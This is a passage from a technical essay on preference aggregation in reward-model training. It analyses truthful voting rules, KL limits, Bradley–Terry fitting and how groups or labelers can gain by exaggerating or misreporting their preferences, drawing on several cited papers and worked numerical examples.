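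The provider can also set one limit on the total divergence over many prompts. A group that cares a lot about some prompts can then honestly report larger gaps there, and training will change the model's answers to those prompts more. The limit must not depend on the reports, because groups would have a reason to exaggerate again if the provider loosened it whenever the measured reward looked promising. Real training only approximates the best distribution on the menu, so groups may still gain slightly by lying.

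### Several groups

Adding several groups' rewards under a hard limit would bring back the incentive to lie, because each group could then try to outweigh the others. The provider can avoid this by drawing one group at random and using only that group's report. A group's report matters only if that group is drawn, and in that case the group does best by reporting honestly. The provider can draw once and train one model, or train a model for each group and draw again for every request.

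The table gives each group's expected reward under four truthful rules when both groups are equally likely to be drawn. The first column of numbers uses the two groups from the running example. In the second, both groups have group 1's rewards.

| Rule | Opposed groups | Identical groups |
|---|---|---|
| Random dictatorship | 0.500 | 1.000 |
| Random group, hard KL limit of 0.575 | 0.517 | 0.919 |
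| Random group, quadratic lottery | 0.537 | 0.827 |
| B if both prefer it to an even chance of A or C | 0.600 | 0.600 |

The rules that do better when the groups disagree do worse when they agree. With identical groups, A is everyone's favorite, but the KL limit gives it a probability of only 0.820 and the quadratic lottery only 0.607, so both rules fail unanimity. The gains from compromise are also modest. The untrained model gives each group 0.533 whether the groups are identical or opposed, so with opposed groups the KL limit does slightly worse than no training and the quadratic lottery barely does better.

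### The loss of total utility

These results cover one example, but Filos-Ratsikas and Miltersen (2018), in *Truthful Approximations to Range Voting*, studied what truthful rules can guarantee in general. They scale each voter's utilities to run from 0 to 1 and add them up. They score a rule by the ratio of its expected total to the best outcome's total, in the worst case over all possible utilities. With two outcomes, majority voting achieves a ratio of 1.

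With m outcomes, choosing one at random guarantees only about 1/m of the best total, and so does choosing a random voter's favorite. Filos-Ratsikas and Miltersen improve on both with a rule that uses only rankings. With probability 3/4 it picks an outcome at random from all m, and otherwise it picks at random from a random voter's top √m outcomes, rounded down. This guarantees at least 0.37·m^(−3/4) of the best total. *Maximization of Relative Social Welfare on Truthful Cardinal Voting Schemes* (Lee, 2013) raised the guarantee to the order of m^(−2/3). Lee's rule chooses a random voter's favorite half the time, and otherwise picks from a random voter's top m^(1/3) outcomes, rounded down.

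No rule that uses only rankings can guarantee more than the order of m^(−2/3) when there are many voters. The same limit applies to rules that use utilities but take them from only one randomly drawn ballot. To see why, suppose there are 1,000 outcomes, one of which is a compromise. Each of 999 voters likes a different one of the other outcomes, gives the rest almost no utility and ranks the compromise last. Another 100 voters value the compromise at nearly 1 but rank it just below nine others, with a different nine for each voter. The compromise has a total utility of nearly 100, and no other outcome has much more than 2.

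A truthful rule that uses only one ballot and treats all outcomes alike must give the compromise no more probability than any outcome ranked above it. Even if the ballot comes from one of the 100 supporters, the compromise gets a probability of at most one tenth. Its overall probability is therefore at most about 1%, and the expected total is about 3 instead of 100. Voting on a random pair of outcomes doesn't help, because only one pair in 500 includes the compromise.

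The known limits on truthful rules that combine utilities from several ballots are much weaker. Filos-Ratsikas and Miltersen prove that no truthful rule guarantees 0.94 of the highest total utility. In their example, the first two voters like B best and the third likes C best. A is worth 0.7 to the first voter and 0.8 to each of the others. The totals are 2.3 for A, 2 for B and 1 for C. A rule that guaranteed 0.94 would have to choose A with a probability of at least 0.54, which gives the first voter an expected utility of at most 0.838. If this voter claimed that A was worth almost nothing, B would have the highest reported total. The rule would then have to choose B often enough to give this voter at least 0.88, so the voter would gain by lying.

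The gap between 0.94 and m^(−2/3) is wide, and Filos-Ratsikas and Miltersen point out that nobody has fully described the truthful rules that use utilities. They prove a stricter upper bound when voters may value some outcomes exactly equally and there are vastly more outcomes than voters. No truthful rule can then guarantee more than the order of log log m / log m, which approaches zero as m grows.

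With three outcomes and many voters, a truthful rule that uses intensity can guarantee more than any truthful rule that uses only rankings. The best guarantee from rankings alone is between 0.616 and 0.641 of the highest possible total utility. Picking a random voter and applying the quadratic lottery guarantees about 0.618. Doing this 71% of the time, and otherwise choosing a random voter's favorite, guarantees more than 0.660.

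However, rules that use only one ballot can't guarantee more than 0.75 of the highest possible total utility. Suppose two voters have different favorites and both value the same second choice at nearly 1. Such a rule picks the second choice with probability at most one half, so the expected total is at most about 1.5 out of a possible 2.

A language model has so many possible responses to a prompt that a guarantee of order m^(−2/3) is close to zero. Such guarantees describe the worst case, and real groups may rarely have such awkward preferences. Still, the three-outcome results suggest that intensity is more useful when the provider first narrows the responses to a short list.

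### Continuity

Ehlers, Majumdar and colleagues (2016) prove in *Continuity and Incentive Compatibility in Cardinal Voting Mechanisms* that a truthful rule must ignore intensity and use only rankings if it meets a certain continuity condition. This seems to rule out the quadratic lottery, but whether it does depends on the exact condition.

In their model, participants report raw utilities without ties, on any scale. They first show that a truthful rule gives the same lottery for a utility function u as for 2u, except possibly at rare points. These exceptions disappear if the rule is continuous in the ordinary sense, meaning that small changes in a report that keep the ranking lead to small changes in the lottery. Such a rule can still depend on how close the middle outcome is to the favorite.

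Intensity drops out only if the rule is *uniformly* continuous for each ranking. For any tolerance, there must be a single distance δ such that two reports with that ranking less than δ apart produce lotteries within the tolerance, wherever the reports lie. Heo and Manjunath (2025) explain in *Ordinality in Random Allocation* why this condition is so strong. If we shrink any two utility functions with the same ranking toward zero, they come as close together as we like, so their lotteries must converge. But truthfulness makes the lottery independent of scale, so the lotteries must have been the same from the start.

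The quadratic lottery is continuous but not uniformly continuous. The reports (0.001, 0.0001, 0) and (0.001, 0.0009, 0) differ by less than 0.001, but the middle outcome is worth 0.1 of the favorite in the first and 0.9 in the second. The lottery gives that outcome a probability of 0.2 under the first report and 0.467 under the second, and scaling both reports down further doesn't narrow the gap. Ehlers and colleagues use a similar quadratic rule to show that ordinary continuity isn't enough for their conclusion.

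If the unit of utility is arbitrary, there is little reason to demand uniform continuity, because whether two reports are close depends on the unit chosen. The condition makes more sense when the numbers contain errors of a fixed size. For example, if a provider's estimated rewards all lie within 0.001 of each other, rescaling them to run from 0 to 1 may magnify noise.

Heo and Manjunath use a milder condition, which applies only to normalized utilities. For three people who each receive one of three objects, they show that a truthful rule must ignore intensity if it is efficient and nobody can change another person's lottery without changing their own. The quadratic lottery meets the milder condition when everyone shares one outcome, but it is far from efficient because it can choose an outcome that everyone likes least.

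Van der Stel and colleagues prove that if a truthful rule's probabilities are twice continuously differentiable in the reports, the rule must be a mixture of unilateral rules. A duple rule's probabilities jump when a participant switches preference between its two options. Averaging over a continuum of duple rules can remove the jumps, but it can't make the probabilities twice continuously differentiable.

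### Giving up dominant strategies

The standard so far has been that honesty must be best whatever the others report. Bayesian incentive compatibility is weaker and requires only that honesty be best on average, given a participant's beliefs about the others and the assumption that they are honest. A rule is efficient if no other rule could raise one participant's average utility, taken before anyone's preferences are known, without lowering another's. *A General Impossibility Theorem on Pareto Efficiency and Bayesian Incentive Compatibility* (Kikuchi and Koriyama, 2023) shows that, even under the weaker standard, only dictatorships are both efficient and incentive compatible if all combinations of utilities are possible and their joint distribution has a density. Any other efficient rule maximizes a weighted sum of the reports, and a participant with no more than half the weight gains by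 exaggerating how good the best outcome is and how bad the worst is.

Smaller improvements are still possible. *Robust mechanism design and dominant strategy voting rules* (Börgers and Smith, 2014) starts from random dictatorship and lets participants agree on a compromise. Each participant submits a ranking and a set of acceptable outcomes. If some outcomes are acceptable to everyone, a randomly drawn participant's ranking decides among them. Otherwise, the rule is an ordinary random dictatorship.

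In the running example, if both groups accept B as well as their favorites, B is the only outcome they both accept, and each group gets 0.6 instead of 0.5. Any group can guarantee itself at least what it would get under random dictatorship by accepting only its favorite and ranking the outcomes honestly.

Whether a group should accept B depends on what it believes about the other group's preferences. If group 2 likes C best and accepts B, then accepting B raises group 1's expected reward from 0.5 to 0.6. If group 2 likes B best, random dictatorship would give group 1 an even chance of A or B, worth 0.8, and accepting B reduces this to 0.6. Group 1 should therefore accept B only if it thinks the first case is more than twice as likely as the second. No choice is best under all beliefs, so Hylland's theorem doesn't apply to the rule, even though the rule can satisfy unanimity.

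Börgers and Smith prove that, as long as no participant is certain to be the dictator, this rule has an equilibrium in which nobody expects to do worse than under random dictatorship, and in some situations participants expect to do better. The improvement is only in what participants expect, given their own preferences and beliefs. Group 1 may accept B and then find that group 2 liked B best. They also show that, judged by participants' actual preferences, no rule can improve on random dictatorship without sometimes making someone worse off. An earlier draft, *Robust Mechanism Design and Dominant Strategy Voting Rules* (Börgers and Smith, 2011), proved a stronger result for two participants: no rule can improve on random dictatorship without sometimes lowering the sum of their utilities.

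Participants need beliefs about one another's preferences. These beliefs may be wrong or contradict each other, and the provider doesn't need to know them, but participants must correctly anticipate how someone with given preferences and beliefs would act. The proof also assumes that each participant has only finitely many possible combinations of preferences and beliefs. Even then, a compromise depends on what the groups expect of each other. If each expects the other to accept only its favorite, neither gains by accepting anything more, and the result is the same as under random dictatorship.

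## Intensities from comparisons and from stated payments

### Reward gaps from choice frequencies

The truthful rules above take utilities as reports, but most providers collect comparisons and let the Bradley–Terry model supply the numbers. Those numbers come from how often labelers choose one response over another. If they choose x over y with frequency p, the gap that fits best is

r(x) − r(y) = ln(p/(1 − p)).

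A frequency of 90% gives a gap of ln 9, or about 2.2, and 99% gives about 4.6. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) proves that Bradley–Terry training minimizes the average KL divergence between the observed choice probabilities and the model's. The training therefore recovers choice frequencies, or the closest approximation that a reward function allows.

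How often a person prefers one response to another reveals the intensity of that preference only if people choose less consistently when two responses are closer in value, and if consistency falls at the same rate for everyone. The first condition is plausible, but the second often fails. In *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, Xing (2026) analyzes an experiment in which 25 people judged which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. The experimenters set the angles, so the true gap is known. The participants' consistency varied by a factor of six. With a gap of one step, the fitted curves imply that the least consistent person chose correctly about 61% of the time and the most consistent about 94%. A Bradley–Terry model would give the most consistent person rewards six times as large as the least consistent person's for the same bars.

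*Finding the Signal in the Spam* (Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) models the probability that a worker chooses x over y as σ(β·(r(x) − r(y))), where β is the worker's reliability. Doubling every reward and halving every β leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so the data can't determine the scale of the rewards. The paper sets the scale by convention, centering the rewards at zero and giving them a root-mean-square of 1.

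If a labeler's β is the same for every pair, the ratios between the reward gaps are still correct. Expected utility theory gives no more than this for one person. Adding rewards across people requires a common unit, and the Bradley–Terry model uses the consistency of each labeler's choices.

If β varies between pairs, even the proportions are wrong. In an example from Xing, three responses A, B and C have true rewards of 2, 1 and 0. Labelers choose A over B 60% of the time, A over C 60% and B over C 88%, so every majority favors the better response. But when all three pairs are equally common, the fitted rewards are about 0.98 for A, 1.11 for B and 0 for C, which puts B first.

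### Inflating by answering consistently

A labeler can therefore inflate their rewards without stating a number. The table shows how often a labeler with group 1's rewards from the running example (1, 0.6 and 0) would choose the better response under the Bradley–Terry model, and how often they would have to choose it to double or quadruple the fitted rewards.

| Pair | Honest | Doubled | Quadrupled |
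|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 60% | 69% | 83% |
| B over C | 65% | 77% | 92% |
| A over C | 73% | 88% | 98% |

The labeler only has to choose the better response in some cases where they would otherwise have picked the worse one. With a KL penalty, doubling helps the labeler even when the provider trains on group 1's rewards alone. Kleine Buening and colleagues would call this labeler strategic, but the extra consistency comes entirely from choosing the response the labeler really prefers. The provider can't distinguish this labeler from one who is just more careful using the answers alone.

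When a group has many members, the frequency also depends on how much they agree. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, define the probability of preferring x to y as the share of people who prefer x. A probability of 90% may then mean that nine people in ten slightly prefer x while the tenth finds it unbearable. Defining the probability this way also gives groups a reason to coordinate their votes. If 60 of 100 members prefer A to B and everyone votes sincerely, the fitted gap is about 0.4. If 39 of the other 40 agree to vote with the majority, the gap rises to 4.6.

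If x wins every comparison, no finite gap is best, because the loss keeps falling as the gap grows. Fang and colleagues cite Ford's 1957 condition that a unique finite fit exists only if, however we divide the responses into two sets, each set contains a response that beat one in the other set at least once. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues show that the KL penalty cannot offset an infinite gap, so the trained model never gives the losing response, whatever the value of λ. An infinite gap can arise by chance when there are few labels. If the true frequency with which x wins is 80%, three labels will all favor x about half the time.

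Providers can keep the gap finite by regularizing the reward model, for example by adding a penalty for large rewards. Suppose the penalty is half the square of the gap. If all comparisons favor x, the fitted gap is 1.63 after ten comparisons and 3.36 after 100. If the labeler chooses x 90% of the time, the gaps are 1.24 and 1.99. Always choosing x still produces a larger gap, but the increase is limited and depends on the number of comparisons.

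### One label per pair

These calculations assume that the provider sees each pair many times. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, point out that real datasets typically contain only one comparison of any two responses, which can't show how often a labeler would make the same choice again. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2024), in *Iterative Data Smoothing*, give an example in which the first of three responses has a reward of 1 and the other two have 0. Labelers compare the first two responses 1,000 times, but the first and third only once. That single label pushes the fitted gap between the first and third to plus or minus infinity. With probability 27%, the label favors the third response, which then appears to be the best.

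A neural network reduces this problem because it gives similar responses similar rewards. The relevant frequency then comes from many similar pairs on different prompts. Suppose that in 100 pairs only one response cites sources, and a labeler chooses that response 90 times. A network that detects only this feature will give responses with sources a reward about 2.2 higher. The labeler can raise this difference to 4.6 by choosing the response with sources 99 times.

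To do so, the labeler has to ignore accuracy, length and everything else that would have favored the other response in nine of those pairs. This is reshaping, because it gives sources more weight relative to other qualities. A labeler who always picks the response with the higher true reward is inflating, because any multiple of the true reward function predicts every choice correctly and larger multiples fit better.

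Signals such as response time may reveal intensity when a single choice can't. In the experiment with tilted bars, Xing found that a choice carried 0.33 bits of information about which bar was closer but only 0.0001 bits about the size of the gap. Response time carried 0.035 bits about the size. People took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds when the gap was largest. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) trains reward models to give larger reward gaps to comparisons that a labeler answered faster. In simulations, this method matched the Bradley–Terry model's performance with 61% to 83% of the data.

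The method compares response times only within groups of similar comparisons, such as those from one labeler, and uses only their order. A labeler would therefore gain nothing by answering everything twice as fast. But a labeler who knew about the method could make the preferences they cared about most look stronger by answering those comparisons quickly and the rest slowly.

### Why the best model depends on intensity

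Whitfill and Slocum propose asking labelers for intensities directly. They first prove that no training algorithm can always find the best available model from ordinal data, which show only which response is better. In their proof, one model gives the better answer to prompt 1 and another gives the better answer to prompt 2. Two developers agree about which answers are better but disagree about which prompt matters more. Both would give the same comparisons, so the algorithm must choose the same model for both, and one developer gets the model that is worse for them.

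In one illustration, model A corrects a critical medical error, an improvement worth 100. Model B is better by 0.2 on each of two other prompts. B wins two of the three comparisons, although A is better overall by 99.6.

The proof assumes that labelers always choose the better response. If they made mistakes as the Bradley–Terry model assumes, repeated comparisons would reveal the gaps, so Whitfill and Slocum need a second argument. One pair of responses might differ only in an obvious spelling mistake, while in another pair one response contains dangerous medical advice. Nearly everyone would choose the better response in both pairs, so a Bradley–Terry model would treat the two improvements as equally important.

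An important difference can also get too small a gap. Suppose 60% of labelers notice a wrong dosage and the rest choose at random. The correct answer then wins 80% of the time and gets a gap of 1.4, while a spelling correction that wins 99% of the time gets 4.6. Xing makes the same point about comparisons that are hard because the important difference is hidden. Win frequencies are therefore a poor measure of importance even when all the labelers are honest.

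### The willingness-to-pay data

Whitfill and Slocum asked labelers for the most they would pay to get the better response instead of the worse one. If w is the stated amount for replacing y with y′, the reward model minimizes the sum of

(r(y′) − r(y) − w)²

over all the items. Whitfill and Slocum prove that training on these rewards selects the best available model if the data cover every prompt and pair of responses, the stated amounts are correct, and each extra dollar is worth the same to the person paying.

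Whitfill and Slocum's dataset contains over 25,000 items, each with a prompt and two responses, from Chatbot Arena (a website where users compare language models) and an Anthropic dataset. Five labelers supplied the amounts, with only one labeler for each training item. They reported that stating an amount added roughly 6% to 10% to the time per item. Some of the values are not dollar amounts, because Whitfill and Slocum also tried asking for values relative to a reference improvement worth 1. In one item with a high value, 6.34, the worse answer to a question about data structures was just a spreadsheet error code. In an item valued at 0.13, both answers explained the term "nuclear family", and one was more formal and informative.

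To put the labelers on a common scale, they divided each labeler's amounts by that labeler's standard deviation. They justify this by proving that multiplying all rewards by a positive constant doesn't change the preferences those rewards represent. The proof applies only when every labeler has the same constant, because separate constants change how much each labeler's items count. If one labeler happened to receive more items with serious errors, that labeler's amounts would vary more, and the division would make those errors count for less.

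Whitfill and Slocum then trained one model on the amounts and a Bradley–Terry model on the choices alone, and used both to predict amounts for items held out from training. The first model's mean squared error was 55.92% lower. The stated amounts therefore contain consistent information that the Bradley–Terry model doesn't recover from choices, but the test doesn't show that labelers stated them honestly. If a labeler always exaggerated the value of citing sources, a model trained on the exaggerated amounts would also predict the held-out ones well.

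They also argue that the Bradley–Terry model implies a logistic distribution of amounts, whereas the actual distribution has a sharper peak and thinner tails. This argument is weaker because the model's logistic curve describes choices between two given responses and doesn't restrict how gaps vary across pairs.

### Results after training

The training experiments use direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. Whitfill and Slocum compare DPO with a version that fits the stated amounts.

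In the first experiment, two models differed on only three prompts, so labelers could judge the models as a whole. The version that used amounts favored the model that the labeler preferred in 90% of 401 cases, compared with 83% for DPO. In the 48 cases where the methods disagreed, the figures were 92% and 33%, which add up to more than 100% because both methods counted as correct when the labeler was indifferent. This is good evidence that the amounts reflect the labelers' overall judgments, at least when labelers have nothing to gain by misstating them.

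The second experiment replaced people with a reward model whose scores served as the true values. Training on the differences between scores produced a mean reward 50% higher than training on choices alone. It did better after 2,000 steps than DPO did after more than 14,000. The experiment shows how useful accurate intensities would be, but doesn't test whether people can supply them.

The third experiment used the real amounts. The two methods favored the preferred response about equally often, 51.6% of the time with amounts and 51.1% with DPO. When Whitfill and Slocum weighted each item by its stated amount, the figures were 56.7% and 52.8%. DPO did better on style, by 66.7% to 55.6%. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark that compares a model's answers with GPT-4's, the win rate was 5.9% with amounts and 3.8% with DPO. The differences are modest, and Whitfill and Slocum give no margins of error,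 but the results fit the claim that amounts direct training toward the improvements people consider important.

### Exaggeration when nobody pays

The labelers never had to pay the amounts they stated. Whitfill and Slocum defend this by citing research on hypothetical bias, the difference between what people say they would pay and what they really would pay (Schmidt and Bijmolt, *Accurately measuring willingness to pay for consumer goods*). Murphy, Allen and colleagues (2005) collected 83 observations from 28 studies for *A Meta-analysis of Hypothetical Bias in Stated Preference Valuation* and found a median ratio of hypothetical to actual amounts of 1.35. Overstating every amount by 35% would keep the proportions between them the same, but the distribution of ratios was strongly skewed, with some far above the median.

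These ratios aren't evidence of how labelers would answer if larger numbers brought them a model they liked better. The five labelers had no such reason to exaggerate. They earned about $15 an hour, plus bonuses for agreement, which encourage labelers to guess the common answer even when their own view is unusual. Whitfill and Slocum report agreement of about 67% on a small separate set of items. They also say that they are optimizing a single preference, the developer's, rather than solving a social choice problem. Their labelers are there to estimate what the developer would want.

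The same method makes it easy for a labeler with a stake in the outcome to exaggerate. Suppose ten labelers judge the same pair, and nine would pay $1 each to have y instead of x, while the tenth would pay $5 to have x. Minimizing squared error gives the average, a gap of 0.4 in favor of y. If the tenth labeler says $20 instead, the gap becomes 1.1 in favor of x. With comparisons, that labeler would have one vote in ten, and the fitted gap would be 2.2 in favor of y. A labeler can also inflate a gap in comparisons by answering consistently, but that takes many answers instead of one number. Dividing by the standard deviation cancels exaggeration that is uniform across items, but not exaggeration on selected items.

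Hypothetical payments don't provide a way around Hylland's theorem, because a stated amount that nobody collects is only another way of reporting a utility.

### What real payments would change

Suppose the provider chose the response with the higher stated total and charged the labelers who wanted it the amounts they had stated. The tenth labeler would no longer say $20 for a response worth $5 to them, but the other nine would now have a reason to understate. Together they value y at $9 and need only a little over $5 to win, so each would like to offer less and let the others make up the difference. If each offers 50 cents, the total is $4.50, and x can win although it is worth less. To make honesty optimal, the provider has to base each labeler's charge on something other than that labeler's own statement.

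Real payments would also change what the amounts measure. A labeler who imagines being the user may say that a good explanation of data structures is worth several dollars, but would probably offer none of their own money for an answer they didn't need. Charges make more sense for customers who will use the model, such as the hospitals in Sun and colleagues' market. Even then, a large hospital might outbid a small clinic that needs the change more, because a dollar matters less to the hospital.

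## Adding two groups' reward models

The simplest way to serve several groups is to charge them nothing and train on the sum of their reward models, weighted by group size. A group can then multiply all its reported rewards by a number c above 1. Its stated preferences over lotteries stay the same, but they count for more in the sum.

### Inflating never hurts the group that does it

Let U(p) be group 1's true expected reward under a model p, multiplied by the group's weight. Let G(p) be everything else in the provider's objective, namely the other groups' weighted rewards minus the penalty. If group 1 is honest, the provider chooses a model p that maximizes U + G. If group 1 inflates, the provider chooses a model p′ that maximizes c·U + G. Since each model is the best one for its own objective,

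U(p) + G(p) ≥ U(p′) + G(p′) and c·U(p′) + G(p′) ≥ c·U(p) + G(p).

Adding the two inequalities cancels every G and leaves

(c − 1)·(U(p′) − U(p)) ≥ 0.

The first factor is positive, so group 1 does at least as well with the inflated report. The proof makes no assumption about the form of the penalty, the number of groups or the set of models the provider can choose from, so it covers both a hard limit on KL divergence and a provider who picks from a short list of finished models. The result holds whatever the other groups report, so group 1 doesn't need to know their reports.

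Real training only comes close to the best model. If it always gets within δ of the maximum, the same steps show that the group can lose at most 2δ/(c − 1) by inflating.

The first inequality also shows that G falls by at least as much as group 1 gains. This fall may come from lower rewards for the other groups or from a larger penalty. If both groups in the running example had group 1's rewards of 1, 0.6 and 0, honest reports would give each group 0.984. If one group doubled its report, both would get 0.997, and the only loss would come from moving the model further from its starting point.

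### The size of the gain

With a KL penalty we can calculate the gain exactly. When group 1 multiplies its rewards by c, the trained model is

p(x) ∝ q(x)·exp((c·r₁(x) + r₂(x))/λ).

As c rises, the logarithm of p(x) changes at the rate (r₁(x) − E[r₁])/λ. The model therefore gives more probability to responses that group 1 likes better than the current average, and less to the others. Multiplying this rate by p(x)·r₁(x) and adding up over all responses gives

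dE[r₁]/dc = (E[r₁²] − E[r₁]²)/λ = Var(r₁)/λ.

The variance measures how much group 1's reward varies from one sampled response to the next. It is zero only if group 1 likes all the responses equally, so otherwise group 1 strictly gains by inflating its reward. The gain is largest when the model still often gives responses that the group values very differently, and it shrinks once the model nearly always gives the group's favorite. The gain is also larger when the penalty is weak.

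The same calculation for group 2 gives a rate of Cov(r₁, r₂)/λ, which is negative when group 2 tends to dislike the responses that group 1 likes.

For a large change in c, we can use an identity from Dymetman (2026), in *Exponential families from a single KL identity*, which relates the KL divergence between two models of this form to their expected rewards. Applying it in both directions and adding the results gives

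gain = λ·(KL(p′‖p) + KL(p‖p′))/(c − 1).

The more the lie changes the model relative to the size of the exaggeration, the more the group gains.

### Doubling in the running example

In the running example, group 1 has rewards of 1, 0.6 and 0 for the responses A, B and C, group 2 has 0, 0.6 and 1, and λ is 0.25. If group 1 doubles its rewards, the sums become 2, 1.8 and 1, so A now has the highest total instead of B. The probability of A rises from 0.237 to 0.681, while B's falls from 0.527 to 0.306 and C's from 0.237 to 0.012.

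| Reports | Group 1's true reward | Group 2's true reward | Total | KL divergence from the starting model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both honest | 0.553 | 0.553 | 1.11 | 0.079 |
| Group 1 doubles | 0.865 | 0.196 | 1.06 | 0.420 |
| Group 1 triples | 0.966 | 0.050 | 1.02 | 0.809 |
| Both double | 0.571 | 0.571 | 1.14 | 0.299 |

Group 1 gains 0.312 by doubling and group 2 loses 0.357. The provider's penalty also increases. According to *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026), training on the wrong reward lowers the true objective, reward minus penalty, by λ times the KL divergence of the new model from the honest one. Here the combined loss is 0.25 × 0.518, or about 0.129.

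Small lies do much less damage. If group 1 inflates its rewards by 10%, it gains 0.047 and group 2 loses 0.046, so the total reward rises slightly. The total can rise because the penalty keeps honest training from reaching the highest total reward, and a little exaggeration counteracts the penalty. The total falls when group 1 exaggerates enough to replace the compromise with its own favorite.

A larger c always gives group 1 a higher reward, so no particular lie is best. If nothing limits the numbers the group may report, it can get as close to a reward of 1 as it likes.

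### When both groups inflate

Doubling is the better choice for group 1 whatever group 2 does. It raises group 1's reward from 0.553 to 0.865 if group 2 is honest, and from 0.196 to 0.571 if group 2 also doubles. Group 2 is in the same position, so we should expect both groups to inflate.

When both groups double their reported rewards, the balance between them stays the same, but the sums are twice the honest ones. The trained model is the one that honest reports would have produced with λ at 0.125. Both groups end up slightly better off than if both had been honest. The provider is worse off because the model has moved almost four times as far from its starting point in KL divergence. If both groups keep inflating their rewards, the model approaches one that always answers B, and the penalty no longer has any effect.

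The provider might anticipate this and double λ. That works if both groups double their rewards, but it can put an honest group at a disadvantage. With λ at 0.5, group 1 would get only 0.298 if it were honest and group 2 doubled its rewards.

A weaker penalty is also risky for the groups if their reward models contain errors. The proof that a group gains by inflating its report applies to the reward function it submits, and a learned function may overrate some responses. Suppose the starting model gives a fourth response, D, with probability 0.001, while A, B and C share the rest equally. Both groups get nothing from D, but group 1's reward model mistakenly gives it 1.5. With honest reports, D has a probability of only 0.005 and group 1's true expected reward is 0.550. If group 1 doubles its report, the probability of D rises to 0.100, but the group's true expected reward still rises, to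 0.778. If it triples its report, the probability of D rises to 0.526 and the group's true expected reward falls to 0.458, which is less than it gets by reporting honestly.

So a careful group has some reason to limit its exaggeration. But the provider can't rely much on this, because the amount of exaggeration that serves the group best may still be large, and a group that trusts its own reward model won't see the danger.

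### A hard limit on divergence

When only one group reports, it gains nothing by inflating its reward model if there is a hard limit on KL divergence. With two groups, a group still gains by inflating its reward model, because this gives the model more weight in the sum.

Suppose the provider sets the limit at 0.079, which produces the same model as before when both groups are honest. If group 1 doubles its reported rewards, the model must still stay within 0.079 of the starting model, but it moves toward A. Group 1's expected reward rises from 0.553 to 0.687, and group 2's falls to 0.388.

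The limit helps in two ways. First, it caps what any lie can achieve, since no model within 0.079 of the start gives group 1 more than 0.692, whereas under the penalty group 1 could approach 1. Second, if both groups double their rewards, the model is the same one that honest reports would have produced. The provider therefore controls how far the model moves, but each group still has a reason to inflate its rewards.

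### Lies that keep the scale fixed

Sun and colleagues study this scheme for any number of groups. They normalize the reward functions, which rules out plain inflating, and they don't allow negative rewards. But a group can still overstate its size, which multiplies its rewards in the sum just as inflating does. By the proof above, overstating never hurts the group.

Their theorems therefore concern the remaining lies, which change the relative positions of the rewards. They assume the trained model always gives every response a nonzero probability, and show how honesty fails in two situations.

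In Theorem 4.2, the group's least favorite response has a reward above 0. The group can then do better than honesty, whatever the others report, by giving that response a lower reward. To see why, we can look at the condition that the best model satisfies. If the penalty is the average of f(p(x)/q(x)) under the starting model, where f is a convex function, then

f′(p(x)/q(x)) = (weighted sum of the reported rewards for x) − μ,

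where μ is the same for all responses and makes the probabilities add up to 1. When the group lowers the reward of one response, that response becomes less likely and μ has to fall, which makes all the others more likely. Probability moves from the group's worst response to better ones.

For example, suppose group 1 valued C at 0.2 instead of 0, with everything else as before. Its expected reward would be 0.510 if it reported honestly and 0.600 if it reported 0 for C. The one trivial exception to the theorem is a group that likes all responses equally, which can't gain from any lie.

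Theorem 4.3 deals with groups whose lowest reward is already 0, like both groups in the running example. Such a group may still gain by changing the reward of a response in the middle. Sun and colleagues measure the effect of raising the reward of a response z with the function

t(z) = Σ (r(z) − r(x))·q(x)/f″(p(x)/q(x)),

where r is the group's true reward function and p is the model after honest training. They assume that f is smooth and strongly convex, which means that its curvature never falls below some positive number. If t(z) isn't zero for some z with a reward strictly between 0 and 1, and the highest reward must be 1, honesty is not optimal.

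The formula becomes much simpler with a KL penalty. Then f″(p(x)/q(x)) equals λ·q(x)/p(x), so

t(z) = (r(z) − E[r])/λ.

A group should therefore overstate the value of a response it values above its average reward from the trained model, and understate the value of one it values below that average. In the running example, group 1 values B at 0.6 and gets 0.553 on average, so it should overstate B's value. If it reports 1 for B, the model answers B with probability 0.846 and group 1's average reward rises to 0.585. Group 2 also gains, because it values B above its own average.

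Sun and colleagues say the condition in Theorem 4.3 is highly likely to hold. With a KL penalty, they are clearly right for any group with intermediate rewards, since honest reporting can be optimal only if all of those rewards exactly equal the average. The theorem doesn't apply to a group that gives every response either 0 or 1. Such a group already reports the extremes, and under a KL penalty it can't gain by misreporting within those bounds.

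Sun and colleagues also consider a version in which each group's rewards must add up to 1. A group can then overstate B only by lowering another reward, and the theorem needs a further condition. With a KL penalty, the condition is that some response is less likely than B and has a reward for the group that is above 0 but no higher than B's.

The lie in Theorem 4.3 depends on what the others report. If group 2 had the same rewards as group 1, group 1's average would be 0.984, and it would gain by understating B instead of overstating it. A group that guesses wrong about the others can therefore lose by lying. This makes Theorem 4.3 weaker than Theorem 4.2, in which a single lie beats honesty whatever the others report. In an earlier abstract, Sun and colleagues described truth-telling as strictly dominated under a wide range of training rules, meaning that some other report is always better.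 In the NeurIPS 2025 version, they call it suboptimal under most circumstances, which fits both theorems better.

### Experiments with Llama-2

Sun and colleagues also tested two kinds of lie with Llama-2 7B, an open language model. In one task, the model acted as an assistant, and one group cared about harmlessness and the other about humor. In the other, the model summarized Reddit posts, and one group cared about faithfulness and the other about overall quality. A reward model represented each group's preferences. The groups' sizes were 3 and 7, 5 and 5, or 7 and 3.

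Sun and colleagues trained one model for each reward, then merged the two in different proportions with a method called Rewarded Soups. For each pair of reports, they chose the merged model that scored best on the reported rewards, group sizes and KL penalty, rather than training a new one.

One lie was to multiply the group's size by a factor α. The other was to report

β·(own reward) + (1 − β)·(other group's reward),

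with β above 1, so that the report subtracts part of what the other group wants. When no group had to pay, a group could raise its expected reward with either lie.

When the groups have equal sizes, adding the other group's honest report to the lie gives β times the liar's reward plus (2 − β) times the other group's. At β = 2, the other group has no influence. In the running example, this lie would give group 1 an expected reward of 0.984, compared with 0.865 from doubling. But group 1 would have to know group 2's rewards and report −1 for C. The theorems don't allow negative reports, so this part of the experiment gives liars more freedom than the theory does.

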